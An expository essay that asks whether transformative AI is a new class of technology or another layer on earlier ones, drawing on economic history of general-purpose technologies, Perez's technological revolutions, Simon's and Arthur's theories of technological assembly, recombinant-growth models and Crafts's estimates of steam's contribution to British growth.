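# Is transformative AI a new class of technology or another layer on old ones? The evidence from general-purpose technologies

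## The argument that new technology is built in layers

Most new technologies cannot work without older ones. The World Wide Web sends pages over the internet, the internet connects computers, and computers run on electricity. If the electricity fails, all three stop. Here, a layer is a technology that others need in order to run, and a nested technology is one that needs older layers in order to run.

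Artificial intelligence builds on several layers of earlier technology. Current systems run on computer chips in large data centres, developers trained them mostly on text and images from the web, and most people use them over the internet. Some writers conclude that AI is one more layer and will change the world about as fast and as much as earlier layers did. Others expect it to be a new class of technology.

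The dispute matters to forecasters because they need to know which past events count as evidence about AI. The records of electricity, computing and the internet are a reasonable guide to the coming decades if AI is another layer, but they could be badly misleading if it is something else. Much of the interest is in transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If the layered argument is sound, it is a strong reason to think such an effect unlikely.

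### General-purpose technologies

Economists call the layers that matter most general-purpose technologies, a category that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) defined in *General-Purpose Technologies*. They pointed to the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as technologies that seem to have driven whole eras of growth. These technologies share three properties, they found: much of the economy uses them, they have an inherent potential for technical improvement, and they prompt further inventions in the fields that use them, which the paper calls "innovational complementarities".

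The last of these matters most to the theory. Write *z* for the quality of the core technology and *T* for the level of technology in a sector that uses it. The two are complementary when the gain from raising *T* grows with *z*, and the gain from raising *z* grows with *T*. For example, a cheaper and faster chip makes it worthwhile for a carmaker to develop electronic engine control. Carmakers then buy more chips, and the larger market pays for the next round of chip research, which makes further inventions in cars worth attempting. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, describe this as a feedback loop between the industry that produces the technology and the industries that use it. The loop counteracts the diminishing returns that research would otherwise face, and in their account it distinguishes a general-purpose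 technology from one that is merely useful.

The loop can also run slowly. A chipmaker collects only part of what carmakers gain from a better chip, so it has less incentive to invest than would be best for the economy as a whole. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg saw most general-purpose technologies as openings for further work by their users, not finished solutions, and observed that the electric motor did more for factories than cut their energy bills. Firms had to reorganise and invent around the motor to get the larger gains, a process economists call co-invention.

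A technology can have all three properties and still depend on earlier technologies. Semiconductors, for example, need electricity to work, yet they qualify as a general-purpose technology. So AI's dependence on older technologies does not settle whether it is a general-purpose technology in its own right. Agrawal and colleagues leave the question open. They say AI might be a new general-purpose technology, an extension of the information technology that has been spreading since the 1950s, one aspect of a broader technology of data science, or not a general-purpose technology at all.

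### Perez's five revolutions

Carlota Perez, a British-Venezuelan scholar of innovation, gives the clearest statement of the layered view. She analyses groups of related technologies rather than single ones. In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) repeats the definition of a technological revolution from her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* as a "strongly interrelated constellation of technical innovations" that can overturn the whole economy and drive a long upsurge of development. The constellation generally includes a cheap input that every industry can use, often a source of energy and sometimes a material. It also brings new products and processes, and a new infrastructure that usually makes transport or communication faster, more reliable and much cheaper.

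Carlota Perez came to the idea while studying the oil price shock in Venezuela in the 1970s, as she told Lebdioui (2025) in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*. She found that nearly everything in modern production used oil or electricity or contained a petrochemical material. When she asked what would happen once oil was expensive, she noticed that the price of microelectronics was falling, and concluded that cheap chips would replace cheap oil as the driver of innovation.

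Perez counts five such revolutions since the 1770s. The table lists the dates from her essay, the infrastructures she names there and elsewhere, and technologies she places partway through a revolution.

| Start | Revolution | New infrastructure | Technologies that arrived partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770s | Industrial revolution: machines and factories | Canals | |
| 1830s | Steam, coal, iron and railways | Railways | Bessemer steel (1860s) |
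| 1870s | Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Transcontinental railways, steamship routes, transoceanic telegraph | Electrical engineering as a branch of industry (1890s) |
| 1910s | Oil, the automobile and mass production | Highways | Plastics and other synthetics (1930s), early computers (1950s and 1960s) |
| 1970s | Information and communications technology | The internet | AI (2020s) |

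According to a summary by the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger, each revolution has two halves of roughly twenty to thirty years. During the installation period, financiers back many experiments, old industries lose ground, and a bubble forms and bursts. During the deployment period, the new methods become normal and their benefits spread, provided that governments rebuild institutions to suit them. Perez calls this second period a golden age. Eventually the revolution's industries mature at about the same time and run out of ways to raise productivity or find new markets. Profits come under pressure, firms search harder for something radically new, and the next revolution begins.

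By Carlota Perez's dates, the technological revolutions began at irregular intervals of 60, 40, 40 and 60 years. More than half a century has passed since the last one started, so on the intervals alone, a sixth would be about due. But Perez thinks the information revolution cannot be over, because it has not yet had its golden age. In *Research Project*, the page that describes her next book, she gives 50 to 60 years as the normal length of each surge, concedes that the present one has lasted much longer, and lists the reason among the questions the book has to answer.

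### AI as the plastics of the information age

Perez uses this history to distinguish a revolutionary technology from a technological revolution. She writes that AI is almost certainly revolutionary, since it will transform or eliminate many industries and create new ones. But it belongs to a larger revolution that is still spreading, after a first stage of microprocessors, computers and software and a second of the internet and globalisation. The crucial point, in her view, is that AI depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors and computers. She adds that all of them mechanise mental work, whereas earlier machines mechanised manual work.

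Perez's main comparison is with plastics. In the 1930s, midway through the revolution of oil and mass production, industry learned to make polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber. These materials had almost unlimited uses and replaced natural materials in everything from textiles to construction. They cut the cost of packaging, made many skills worthless and ruined several countries that lived by exporting raw materials. Perez nevertheless counts them as a development within the mass-production revolution, just as she counts electricity as a development within the age of steel. In an article quoted on Carlota Perez's *On the Web*, the business scholar Rita McGrath says that plastic brought the petrochemical age into everyone's daily life but did not start it.

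Perez held this view well before ChatGPT. In a March 2019 post, which the newsletter Stratechery reproduced, she compared the present to the 1930s and listed AI with robots, 3D technology and blockchain as powers that society had yet to shape. Wladawsky-Berger reported in March 2024 that when he asked her whether AI might begin a sixth revolution, she replied that it continued the revolution of computing and the internet. In the October 2025 interview she still called AI the "latest addition" to the information revolution. The only visible shift is in her confidence. In the 2024 essay she writes that AI "may plausibly evolve as a third leap", while according to her undated project page, a third wave of transformation has already been under way since the start of the 2020s.

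She also told Lebdioui in the interview that a set of technologies makes a revolution if it raises productivity and cuts costs across the economy, if the knowledge and skills behind its parts reinforce one another, and if it provides new infrastructure that widens markets. Green technology fails on skills, she says, because an expert in solar power is not necessarily an expert in wind. Expertise in microelectronics, computers, software, the internet and AI does carry over from one to another. By that criterion, AI looks like part of the existing group of digital technologies. It also looks weak on infrastructure so far, because although data centres are a vast investment, AI reaches its customers over a network that already existed.

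Part of her conclusion follows from the definition alone. If no single technology can drive a long upsurge, then AI by itself could never be a technological revolution, and neither could the steam engine or the microprocessor. It is still an open question whether AI belongs to the constellation that formed around the microprocessor or will become the centre of another.

Her own history makes that question hard to settle by looking at dependence on older technology. She writes that new technologies of this kind either blend into the revolution under way, as petrochemical materials did, or are forerunners of the next one, as steel, electricity and the computers of the 1950s and 1960s were. All of these depended on older technology and appeared while an earlier revolution was still under way. An observer in 1960 could have classed the computer with nylon, as another product of the age of mass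 production, and the computer's dependence on electricity would not have revealed the mistake.

Perez thinks AI is certain to become part of the digital revolution, but that it could also prepare the way for breakthroughs in biotechnology, nanotechnology and other fields that may be at the centre of an eventual sixth revolution. She imagines that revolution combining AI with biotechnology and new materials. This concession matters more than its place in the essay suggests, because it makes the plastics comparison a judgement about where AI will lead, which nobody can yet check.

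### From dependence to a forecast

The premise of the layered argument, that AI depends on older layers, is true. AI can't run without chips and electricity. It depends on the internet less strictly, because a trained model can run offline, but the internet supplies much of its training material and is its main route to customers. This difference doesn't affect the argument.

People can draw three conclusions from the premise that AI depends on earlier technologies: that it is not a new class of technology, that it will spread slowly, and that its effect on economic growth will stay within the historical range. Perez argues for something close to the first. A forecaster might infer the other two from her historical account. All three conclusions require a further premise beyond AI's dependence on earlier technologies.

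The argument that AI is not a new class of technology because it depends on older ones assumes that a nested technology cannot differ in kind from the layers beneath it. That is hard to believe, since a computer differs from a power station in almost every respect that matters to its users. Many nested technologies do better or more cheaply what their layers already did, but this has to be shown case by case. Perez's point about shared skills would be a better premise. It is a claim about what engineers know, so it could be false of AI even though AI runs on chips.

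The conclusion about speed assumes that each new layer must wait as long as the earlier ones did. If anything, dependence suggests the opposite, because a technology whose lower layers are already built does not have to wait for them. The investor Ruchir Sharma made this point in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of his essay, explains that steam and electricity reached their full potential only decades later, once railways, roads and power grids existed, whereas commercial AI appeared when most people already owned a computer or a smartphone. Less than four years after ChatGPT came out, about 30% of Americans were using AI, five times the share that used electricity, the internet or smartphones at a comparable stage. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), a *Financial Times* column based on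 an interview with Perez, likewise noted that software companies can go global overnight, and put ChatGPT at 700 million weekly users in August 2025.

The case for slowness is stronger for economic effects than for use. Sharma thinks productivity gains may take decades to appear, according to Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same essay. The usual explanation is co-invention. Agrawal and colleagues review studies in which the benefits of information technology arrived years after the spending. One study followed hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals without many local workers who knew health information technology still had substantially higher costs six years later, and had gained little benefit.

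Agrawal and colleagues give the example of AI in an emergency department. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer built a model from 246,265 emergency visits that predicted heart attacks substantially better than physicians did. Doctors can send a patient for a stress test, which costs about $4,000, or go straight to cardiac catheterisation, which is more accurate, more invasive and costs about $28,000. Agrawal and colleagues assigned rough, purely illustrative payoffs to doctors and hospital administrators. When the predicted chance of a heart attack is 15%, both groups prefer to start with the stress test, and at 99% both prefer to skip it. At 50%, the doctors still want the stress test but the administrators do not. The better prediction thus creates a conflict over who decides, and a hospital may reject the tool to avoid that conflict.

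That is a serious reason to expect delay, but it comes from how organisations make decisions and would apply equally to a technology with no layers beneath it. A forecaster who expects AI to spread slowly should therefore base the case on co-invention and ask how much of it each use of AI requires. Agrawal and colleagues make a similar point about the internet. Among 86,879 American business sites in 2000, those in large cities were quicker to adopt the complex applications that needed expert staff, while those in smaller places were somewhat ahead in e-mail and web browsing, which needed little expertise and were more valuable to remote firms.

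The conclusion about growth rests on a missing premise, that AI affects the economy through the same channels as earlier layers and about as strongly. Perez's essay gives no growth rates and no upper limit on growth. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's feedback loop doesn't imply a limit either, because its strength depends on how much the core technology raises research productivity in the fields that use it. A technology that is also a method of invention, making the search for other inventions more productive, could strengthen the loop more than the electric motor did. Perez already grants AI something of this role in her concession about biotechnology and nanotechnology. Five revolutions are also few cases from which to infer a limit. A forecaster in 1750 who treated the past range of growth as a bound would have missed the first of them, even though its machines depended on iron-working and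 mining that were centuries old.

### Four tests of a new class

If dependence on earlier technologies cannot show whether a technology is new in kind, another test is needed. Four are available, each based on a different writer's idea. None of these writers proposed the grouping, which is only a way to compare cases.

The phenomenon test is whether a technology harnesses a natural effect that earlier technology did not use. It is based on the work of the economist W. Brian Arthur, who sees every technology as essentially a natural effect used for some purpose.

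The function test asks whether a technology does a kind of task that earlier technology could not do. It is based on Agrawal and colleagues' observation that each general-purpose technology brings a distinct benefit: steam supplied power, railways supplied transport, the internet made communication cheaper, and AI lowers the cost of prediction, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information. They use the idea to explain which firms adopt a technology first. When it is used to test novelty, the result depends on how broadly one describes the task. Pocket calculators and chatbots do the same kind of task if it is described as "mechanising mental work", in Perez's phrase, but computers, the internet and AI each do something different if the tasks are arithmetic, communication and prediction. People also made predictions long before AI, so a fall in their cost could count as a refinement.

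The paradigm test is based on the work of Giovanni Dosi, an Italian economist who in 1982 extended Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific change to technology. Dosi defined a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving selected technical problems using particular scientific principles and materials. Engineers who share a paradigm agree on which problems are worth attacking, and their steady progress on those problems is a technological trajectory. Extrapolating trends is fairly safe along a trajectory but much less so from one paradigm to the next. The test is whether a technology rests on a different body of knowledge, developed by different firms and professions. Perez says that Dosi's paradigms and trajectories, and her work with the economist Chris Freeman, helped her see why technical change comes in revolutions.

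A technology passes the growth test if it changes the economy's long-run growth rate, not only the level of output. The test draws on the economist Robin Hanson's view of economic history as a short series of growth modes, each far faster than the one before. It is the strictest of the tests and the closest to what people mean by transformative AI.

A technology can pass one of these tests and fail another. Edison's phonograph was the first device to play back recorded sound, but it used only a needle, a membrane and a sheet of tinfoil, all of them ordinary, so it passes the function test and fails the phenomenon test. The LED lamp does the reverse. It lights a room, as filament lamps did, but it draws light from a semiconductor, an effect they did not use, and it came out of a different industry with different knowledge. Neither invention changed the growth rate of the economy.

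Perez's argument about AI mainly addresses the paradigm test. She holds that AI draws on the same knowledge and skills as the rest of computing, and she may well be right. Even if she is, the function test and the growth test would remain undecided. A forecaster could accept her whole account of the information revolution and still expect AI to raise the growth rate.

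## Why complex technologies are assembled from working parts

New technologies probably depend on old ones for reasons beyond historical accident. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the American social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) gave a general reason why complex things, natural or man-made, tend to contain simpler things that are stable by themselves. His argument makes it seem unlikely that another history would have produced something like the web that stood alone, without needing something like the internet.

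### The two watchmakers

Simon made his case with a parable. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Whenever he puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora first makes groups of ten parts that hold together, then joins ten groups into a larger unit, and finally joins ten of these units into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only his work on the group or unit he is assembling.

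Suppose each man has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted by a call while adding a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without interruption. The probability of that is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so he succeeds roughly once in 23,000 attempts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small groups, ten larger units and the watch itself), but each takes only ten steps, and he finishes those without interruption about nine times out of ten.

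Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long as Hora. His shortcut overstates the gap because it counts only five parts per attempt for Hora, the average loss when a call interrupts him, although most of his attempts succeed and use all ten. If *p* is the chance of an interruption at each step, the expected number of steps to complete an assembly of *n* parts is ((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1)/*p*. That gives about 1,170 steps per watch for Hora and 2.3 million for Tempus, a ratio of about 2,000. At ten seconds a step, Hora needs a little over three hours and Tempus needs almost nine months of nonstop work.

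The advantage depends heavily on how often work is interrupted. If the chance of a call falls to 1 in 1,000, the same formula gives about 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,120 for Hora, and Tempus could probably stay in business. Stable sub-assemblies matter most in work where failure is common, such as invention.

Simon's other example is closer to invention, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly will need, on average, fifty billion billion tries. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 tries. The thief learns from each click that part of the solution is right, just as an inventor does from a component that works.

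Simon warned against taking the figures literally. He thought the watchmaker example gave a very conservative estimate of the savings, because the parts arrive in the right order, and that the safe example might overestimate them. He was more confident that the time a complex thing takes to emerge depends on how many stable intermediate forms there are on the way to it. We should therefore expect most of the complex things we see to have working parts, because those without them would rarely have had time to appear.

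Simon also explained why people can work on one part of such a system while knowing little about the rest. His example was a building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room in hours but takes days to even out across the building. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. In the short run their parts behave almost independently, and in the long run each part responds only to the overall behaviour of the others.

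A technology often depends on what the layer beneath it supplies, but very little on how that layer works. A programmer needs a steady electricity supply but doesn't need to know whether it came from coal or wind. The computer can't run without electricity, but its design depends very little on the design of the power station.

### Growing an adder from one kind of gate

Hora already knows how to make a watch, but inventors have no finished design to follow. Arthur and Polak (2004) used simulated logic circuits to investigate whether complex devices can emerge when nobody plans them, in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, which *Complexity* published in 2006. A logic circuit turns one set of ones and zeros into another. A truth table lists the correct output for every possible input, so a computer can check exactly what any circuit does.

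Most runs began with a single component, the NAND gate, which has two inputs and outputs a zero only when both are one. W. Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak also gave the computer a list of needs, meaning useful functions. The simplest was turning a one into a zero and a zero into a one. Harder ones included comparing two numbers and adding two 8-bit numbers, which have eight digits, each a one or a zero.

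At each step the computer chose up to 12 components, wired them together at random and compared the resulting circuit with the list of needs. It kept the circuit if it came closer to meeting a need than any existing one, or if it did the same job as an existing one at lower cost. The new circuit then became a single component that later steps could use, and it replaced the inferior circuit wherever that was in use.

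The computer kept a circuit that met a need imperfectly if it was the best attempt so far. One such circuit, labelled TECH-712, was nearly a 2-bit adder but got the lowest digit of the answer wrong. A later combination added the wiring that corrected the mistake. Like the clicks in Simon's safe, these near misses marked partial progress that the computer could build on.

Within 250,000 steps the basic version produced circuits that could add two 4-bit numbers, test whether two 4-bit numbers were equal, and combine eight inputs in several ways, though no single run produced all of them. A streamlined version, with a shorter list of needs chosen to help build adders, produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. There are more than 10^177,554 possible functions with an 8-bit adder's 16 inputs and nine outputs, and only one of them adds correctly, so a random search would have had almost no chance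 of finding it.

The most informative runs were those in which Arthur and Polak removed needs. A full adder adds three single bits, normally one from each number and one carried over from the previous column, and is the natural building block for larger adders. When they removed it from the streamlined list, the computer did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. The search was also slower with the general list, which was less focused. Some of those runs took more than 675,000 steps to reach a 4-bit adder, though they also built a wider range of other circuits.

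In *An Experiment in Evolution*, an extract from his 2009 book, Arthur describes uneven progress. Little happened for long stretches, then a key circuit appeared and others followed quickly. A full adder might arrive after 32,000 steps, with 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders soon after it. Most circuits were of little use as components, but a few became parts of many others, much as general-purpose technologies do in an economy. The extract also mentions that several runs evolved an 8-bit adder, but omits that, according to the original paper, this required the streamlined design.

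Arthur concludes that radar might not have developed without radio and the demand for radio communication. Graphics chips are a more recent case. *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) recounts how cheap microchips made video games possible, and how the games industry then spurred the development of graphics processors. Deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, later became practical partly because of these processors, which gamers had funded for a different purpose.

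The simulation is weaker evidence about how often real inventors get stuck. The computer kept only circuits that served a listed need, so removing the need for a full adder also removed most of the reason to keep its forerunners. A human engineer can see that a part will be useful later and build it anyway. Arthur and Polak also chose needs that build neatly on one another, since large adders are mostly repetitions of small ones. When they used random truth tables as the difficult needs, the computer often failed to meet them. A step in the simulation doesn't correspond to any number of years, so forecasters cannot use the results to estimate how fast real technology will move.

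A deeper limit is that the model contained all its raw material from the start, because engineers can build every logic function from NAND gates alone. No run could add a new natural effect or get stuck for lack of one. The simulation therefore can't show whether recombination, making new technologies by combining existing ones, would be enough in the real world. It does show that recombination can produce new functions, since a single NAND gate can't add two numbers but the later circuits could.

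### Natural effects at the bottom

Arthur's wider theory covers what the simulation left out. In an essay for New Scientist (2009), he wrote that every technology stands on a pyramid of earlier ones that made it possible. A jet engine, for example, contains a compressor and a turbine. These contain blades and bearings, which depend on ways of making alloys. The bottom of the pyramid consists of natural effects that people have learned to use, such as the expansion of heated gas.

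Arthur (2007) argues in *The structure of invention* that inventing a radically new technology means linking a purpose to an effect that can serve it. His examples include radar, the turbojet and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. Most new building blocks are combinations of existing ones, but Arthur (2009) writes in *Does Technology Evolve?* that "every so often" people create one by using their technologies to capture a newly discovered effect. Most American patents also cover new combinations, and new building blocks have become much rarer.

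X-ray machines drew on both sources. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 with a glass vacuum tube, a high-voltage coil and a fluorescent screen, all of which physicists already had. Within months, doctors were using similar equipment to see broken bones in living patients. Both the radiation and the medical task were new, so the X-ray machine belonged to a new class by the phenomenon test and the function test, even though it could not work without older technology.

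Effects like this one can also start a long series of inventions. Arthur and Polak recall that in 1912 engineers combined the triode, a vacuum tube in which a small voltage controls a stream of electrons, with ordinary circuit parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which produces a steady wave, and the two helped lead to continuous-wave radio and then broadcasting. The later inventions were largely recombinations, but the triode had given engineers a new kind of control over electric current.

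Arthur uses the word domain for a family of technologies that share effects, components and know-how, such as electronics. A domain can begin when engineers first harness an effect, and an existing industry can move from one domain to another. Watchmaking moved to electronics in the 1970s, when manufacturers replaced the balance wheel with a quartz crystal that vibrates at a steady rate when a current drives it. Making a watch now required knowledge of electronics, and many Swiss firms that had mastered springs and gears went out of business. Engineers had already been using quartz to keep time since the 1920s. An industry's knowledge and firms can therefore change completely when it adopts a domain that already exists elsewhere.

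In *The Nature of Technology*, Arthur (2009) writes that the economy "encounters" an important new body of technology rather than simply adopting it, and that industries and the technology both change as they adapt to each other. This is close to what other economists call co-invention, and it gives the same reason to expect delay. Arthur mentions AI as an example only in passing, but the remark shows that someone who thinks all technology comes from earlier technology can still regard AI as an important new body of technology.

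Both sides of the dispute can therefore use Arthur's theory. Those who see AI as another layer can point to the older technologies it is built from. Those who expect a new class can reply that radio and the X-ray machine were also built from older technologies, yet each began a new class.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Each test in Arthur and Polak's model cost almost nothing, since 250,000 steps took about 20 hours of computer time, but real tests cost money. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the American economist Martin Weitzman made that cost the centre of a theory of economic growth. He treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as a plant breeder crosses existing varieties to get better ones. Each successful combination joins the stock of ideas and can be combined again.

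The economist Matt Clancy works through an example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. With *n* ideas there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs. If researchers test every pair and 1% are useful, they then have 149 ideas, which make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new. The table shows seven rounds of the example, with the number of useful pairs rounded down each time.

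| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

The number of useful ideas does not grow dramatically in the first four rounds. In the seventh, researchers would find more than 80 times as many useful ideas as they had at the start of that round. The table includes only pairs of ideas. If combinations of any size are allowed, 266 ideas yield about 10^80 possibilities, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

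If each test cost $1 million, the output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would have paid for 21 million tests. The sixth round would take less than a tenth of that output, but the seventh would take more than seven years of it. From then on, researchers would have more ideas than they could test, so extra ideas would make no difference and progress would depend on how much testing the economy could pay for. If a constant share of tests succeeds and a constant share of income goes to research, growth settles at a steady rate.

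The early part of this process looks like economic history, with a very long period of slow change followed by a sudden rise. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) offer it as an explanation of the Industrial Revolution. In their model, people combine or modify existing goods in the same way for 200,000 years, and a takeoff is certain to come eventually. This may be part of the explanation, but a model in which a takeoff must happen somewhere does little to explain why it happened in eighteenth-century Britain. Many other processes also produce a curve that is flat for a long time and then steep.

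Steady growth could also have a different cause. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021), Charles Jones lets ideas vary in quality and asks how hard it is to beat the best one so far. Clancy illustrates this with a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the best idea is exactly average, about one in two new combinations beats it. If it is one standard deviation above average, about one in six does, and at five standard deviations, fewer than one in 3 million does. In Jones's model, improvements become explosively harder to find while the number of combinations grows explosively, and the two effects offset each other. But this works only if researchers can sort through the possibilities using few resources. If they had to spend resources examining each one, progress would slow down.

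These models all assume that new technology is made from old, yet they can produce stagnation, steady growth or explosive growth. Weitzman's own model allows all three, depending on whether combining ideas becomes harder or easier as they accumulate. So even if all innovation is recombination, that alone does not limit growth. The outcome depends on how hard it is to find and test good combinations, which is why some economists care so much about whether AI could do that work.

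### Dependence as evidence

*An -ology of technology*, a review of Arthur's book in Issues in Science and Technology, asks whether anyone had seriously doubted that technologies arise from other technologies, and what his theory allows us to predict. The complaint about originality is a little harsh, because Arthur's work on harnessed effects and domains goes well beyond the obvious. But the reviewer is right that few people would dispute the basic claim, since it is hard to think of a technology, apart from the very first tools, that did not need earlier ones.

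Dependence on older technology is therefore nearly useless for telling a refinement from a new class. Suppose a forecaster gives an invention a 10% chance of belonging to a new class, then learns that it depends on older technology. If 99% of refinements and 95% of new classes do so, her estimate should fall only to about 9.6%. To move it much further, she needs different evidence, such as the result of the phenomenon test or the paradigm test.

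## Electricity and the steam power before it

Steam engines drove the first commercial power stations, so the electricity that powers modern computing was itself a layer on an older technology. Steam and electricity are also the two general-purpose technologies with the longest records, which makes them good cases for studying how much such a technology adds to growth, and how soon.

### What steam took from older trades

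Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built the first widely successful steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, and a spray of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Outside air pressure then pushed the piston down. The engine burned so much coal that it was practical mainly at coal mines, where poor coal cost almost nothing. Metal founders supplied the cylinders, at first in brass and later in cast iron.

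James Watt's engine, which he patented in 1769, wasted less heat because the steam condensed in a separate vessel and the cylinder could stay hot. But Watt needed a close-fitting piston, since he could no longer seal the gap with cold water as Newcomen had. Nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately enough until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a new machine for boring cannon in 1774 and then adapted the method to cylinders. Watt's first commercial engines started work in 1776.

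Water power in Britain kept growing long after steam engines came into use. According to the estimates used in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004), steam supplied 5,000 horsepower in 1760 and water supplied 70,000. Steam did not catch up until 1830, when each supplied 165,000. By 1870 water power had grown to 230,000 horsepower, but steam supplied more than 2 million. Almost half of that steam power was used in mining and cotton textiles, and hardly any in farming.

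Cost was the main obstacle to the spread of steam power. A horsepower of steam in a Manchester textile mill cost about £20 a year in 1800 and the same in 1830. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, compared with about 30 for Newcomen's. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, showed early in the nineteenth century that high pressure saved fuel, but mills elsewhere could not use it economically until better boilers became available in the 1840s. High-pressure engines cut coal use to about 5 pounds and later to 2. The yearly cost of a horsepower fell to £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

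### How much steam added to growth

Nicholas Crafts, a British economic historian, used growth accounting, which divides measured growth among its sources. He counted two ways steam could raise output per worker: workers could have more steam power to work with, and steam power could become cheaper to supply.

He applies the method to factory and mine engines between 1870 and 1910. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year, and the income from owning engines was about 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.09 percentage points a year. Over the same forty years, the inflation-adjusted cost of a horsepower fell by £3.90. Across the 9.66 million horsepower in use, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national income, which adds about 0.05 points a year and brings the total to 0.14.

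The table gives his estimates for all three uses of steam, in percentage points of growth in output per worker each year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam added almost nothing to Britain's productivity growth during the decades usually called the Industrial Revolution. Its contribution peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent, and most of the peak came from railways, which were built on the steam engine. Even then, steam supplied only roughly a quarter of the growth in output per worker, which averaged about 1.15% a year between 1831 and 1873 on the national figures Crafts quotes.

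These estimates leave out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible in other industries but that did not go to its makers or owners. Crafts thinks they were negligible before 1850, because inventors had developed the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. They may have been much larger after the steadier Corliss engine reached Britain in 1861 and made bigger factories worthwhile. Including them would probably make the late peak sharper.

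An argument from the American economic historian Robert Fogel supports smaller figures. He held that an invention should get no credit for the capital invested in it, because investors would have earned a normal return elsewhere. If only the savings from cheaper steam and transport count, the peak falls from 0.41 points to about 0.21.

Steam was at first a small part of the technological change in the Industrial Revolution. In a companion paper, *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2004), Crafts found that technological change as a whole accounted for all of the acceleration in output per worker.

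### Was electricity new or nested?

Michael Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction in 1831. When a magnet moves past a coil of wire, a current flows in the wire. A generator uses this effect to turn motion into current, and no earlier power technology had used the effect. But something has to move the magnet or the coil, and steam engines did this at Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station, which opened in New York in 1882.

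Electricity was therefore both a new technology and a layer on an older one. It depended less on steam than the history of Pearl Street suggests, because a generator needs a source of motion but not steam in particular, and falling water works just as well. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, a history of how American factories electrified, reports that in 1899 about 85% of the generating capacity that manufacturers owned was hydroelectric. By 1909, 71% of it ran on steam.

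Electricity also changed steam power, the layer beneath it. Power stations became the main market for the steam turbine, which spins much faster than a piston engine and became cheaper per unit of power as it got larger. By about 1917, turbines had overtaken piston engines in electricity generation. Steam power therefore kept improving after factories had stopped using it to drive their machines directly.

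Perez places electricity within the age of steel and argues that electrical equipment and transmission depended on cheap steel. The claim is weakest for the early years. Inventors had working generators before cheap steel was plentiful. They wound copper wire around cores of soft iron, which worked well because it gains and loses magnetism easily. Edison laid copper conductors under the streets of New York, and the line that carried power from Niagara Falls to Buffalo in 1896 ran on wooden poles.

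Her claim is much stronger for the large systems of the twentieth century. Turbine rotors had to withstand great speeds, tall steel towers carried the high-voltage lines, and after 1900 a steel containing silicon cut energy losses in transformers. Devine notes that better steel also led toolmakers to redesign their factory machines in the early 1900s, and that many of the new designs had a place to mount a motor. Cheap steel therefore did much to make electric power cheap and widespread, but electric power could begin without it.

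The steamship is a better example of what Perez has in mind. Crafts attributes its eventual replacement of sail partly to cheap, high-quality steel, which made hulls lighter by the 1880s, and partly to engines that needed less room for coal. Although steel helped the steamship succeed, few people would call the ship a kind of steel.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

A typical factory of 1880 had one steam engine or water wheel. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. More belts ran through holes in the floors to reach the storeys above, and fire could spread through the same holes. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use. Estimates of the power used just to turn them ranged from a third to three-quarters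 of the engine's output. If the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped across a whole room or the whole factory.

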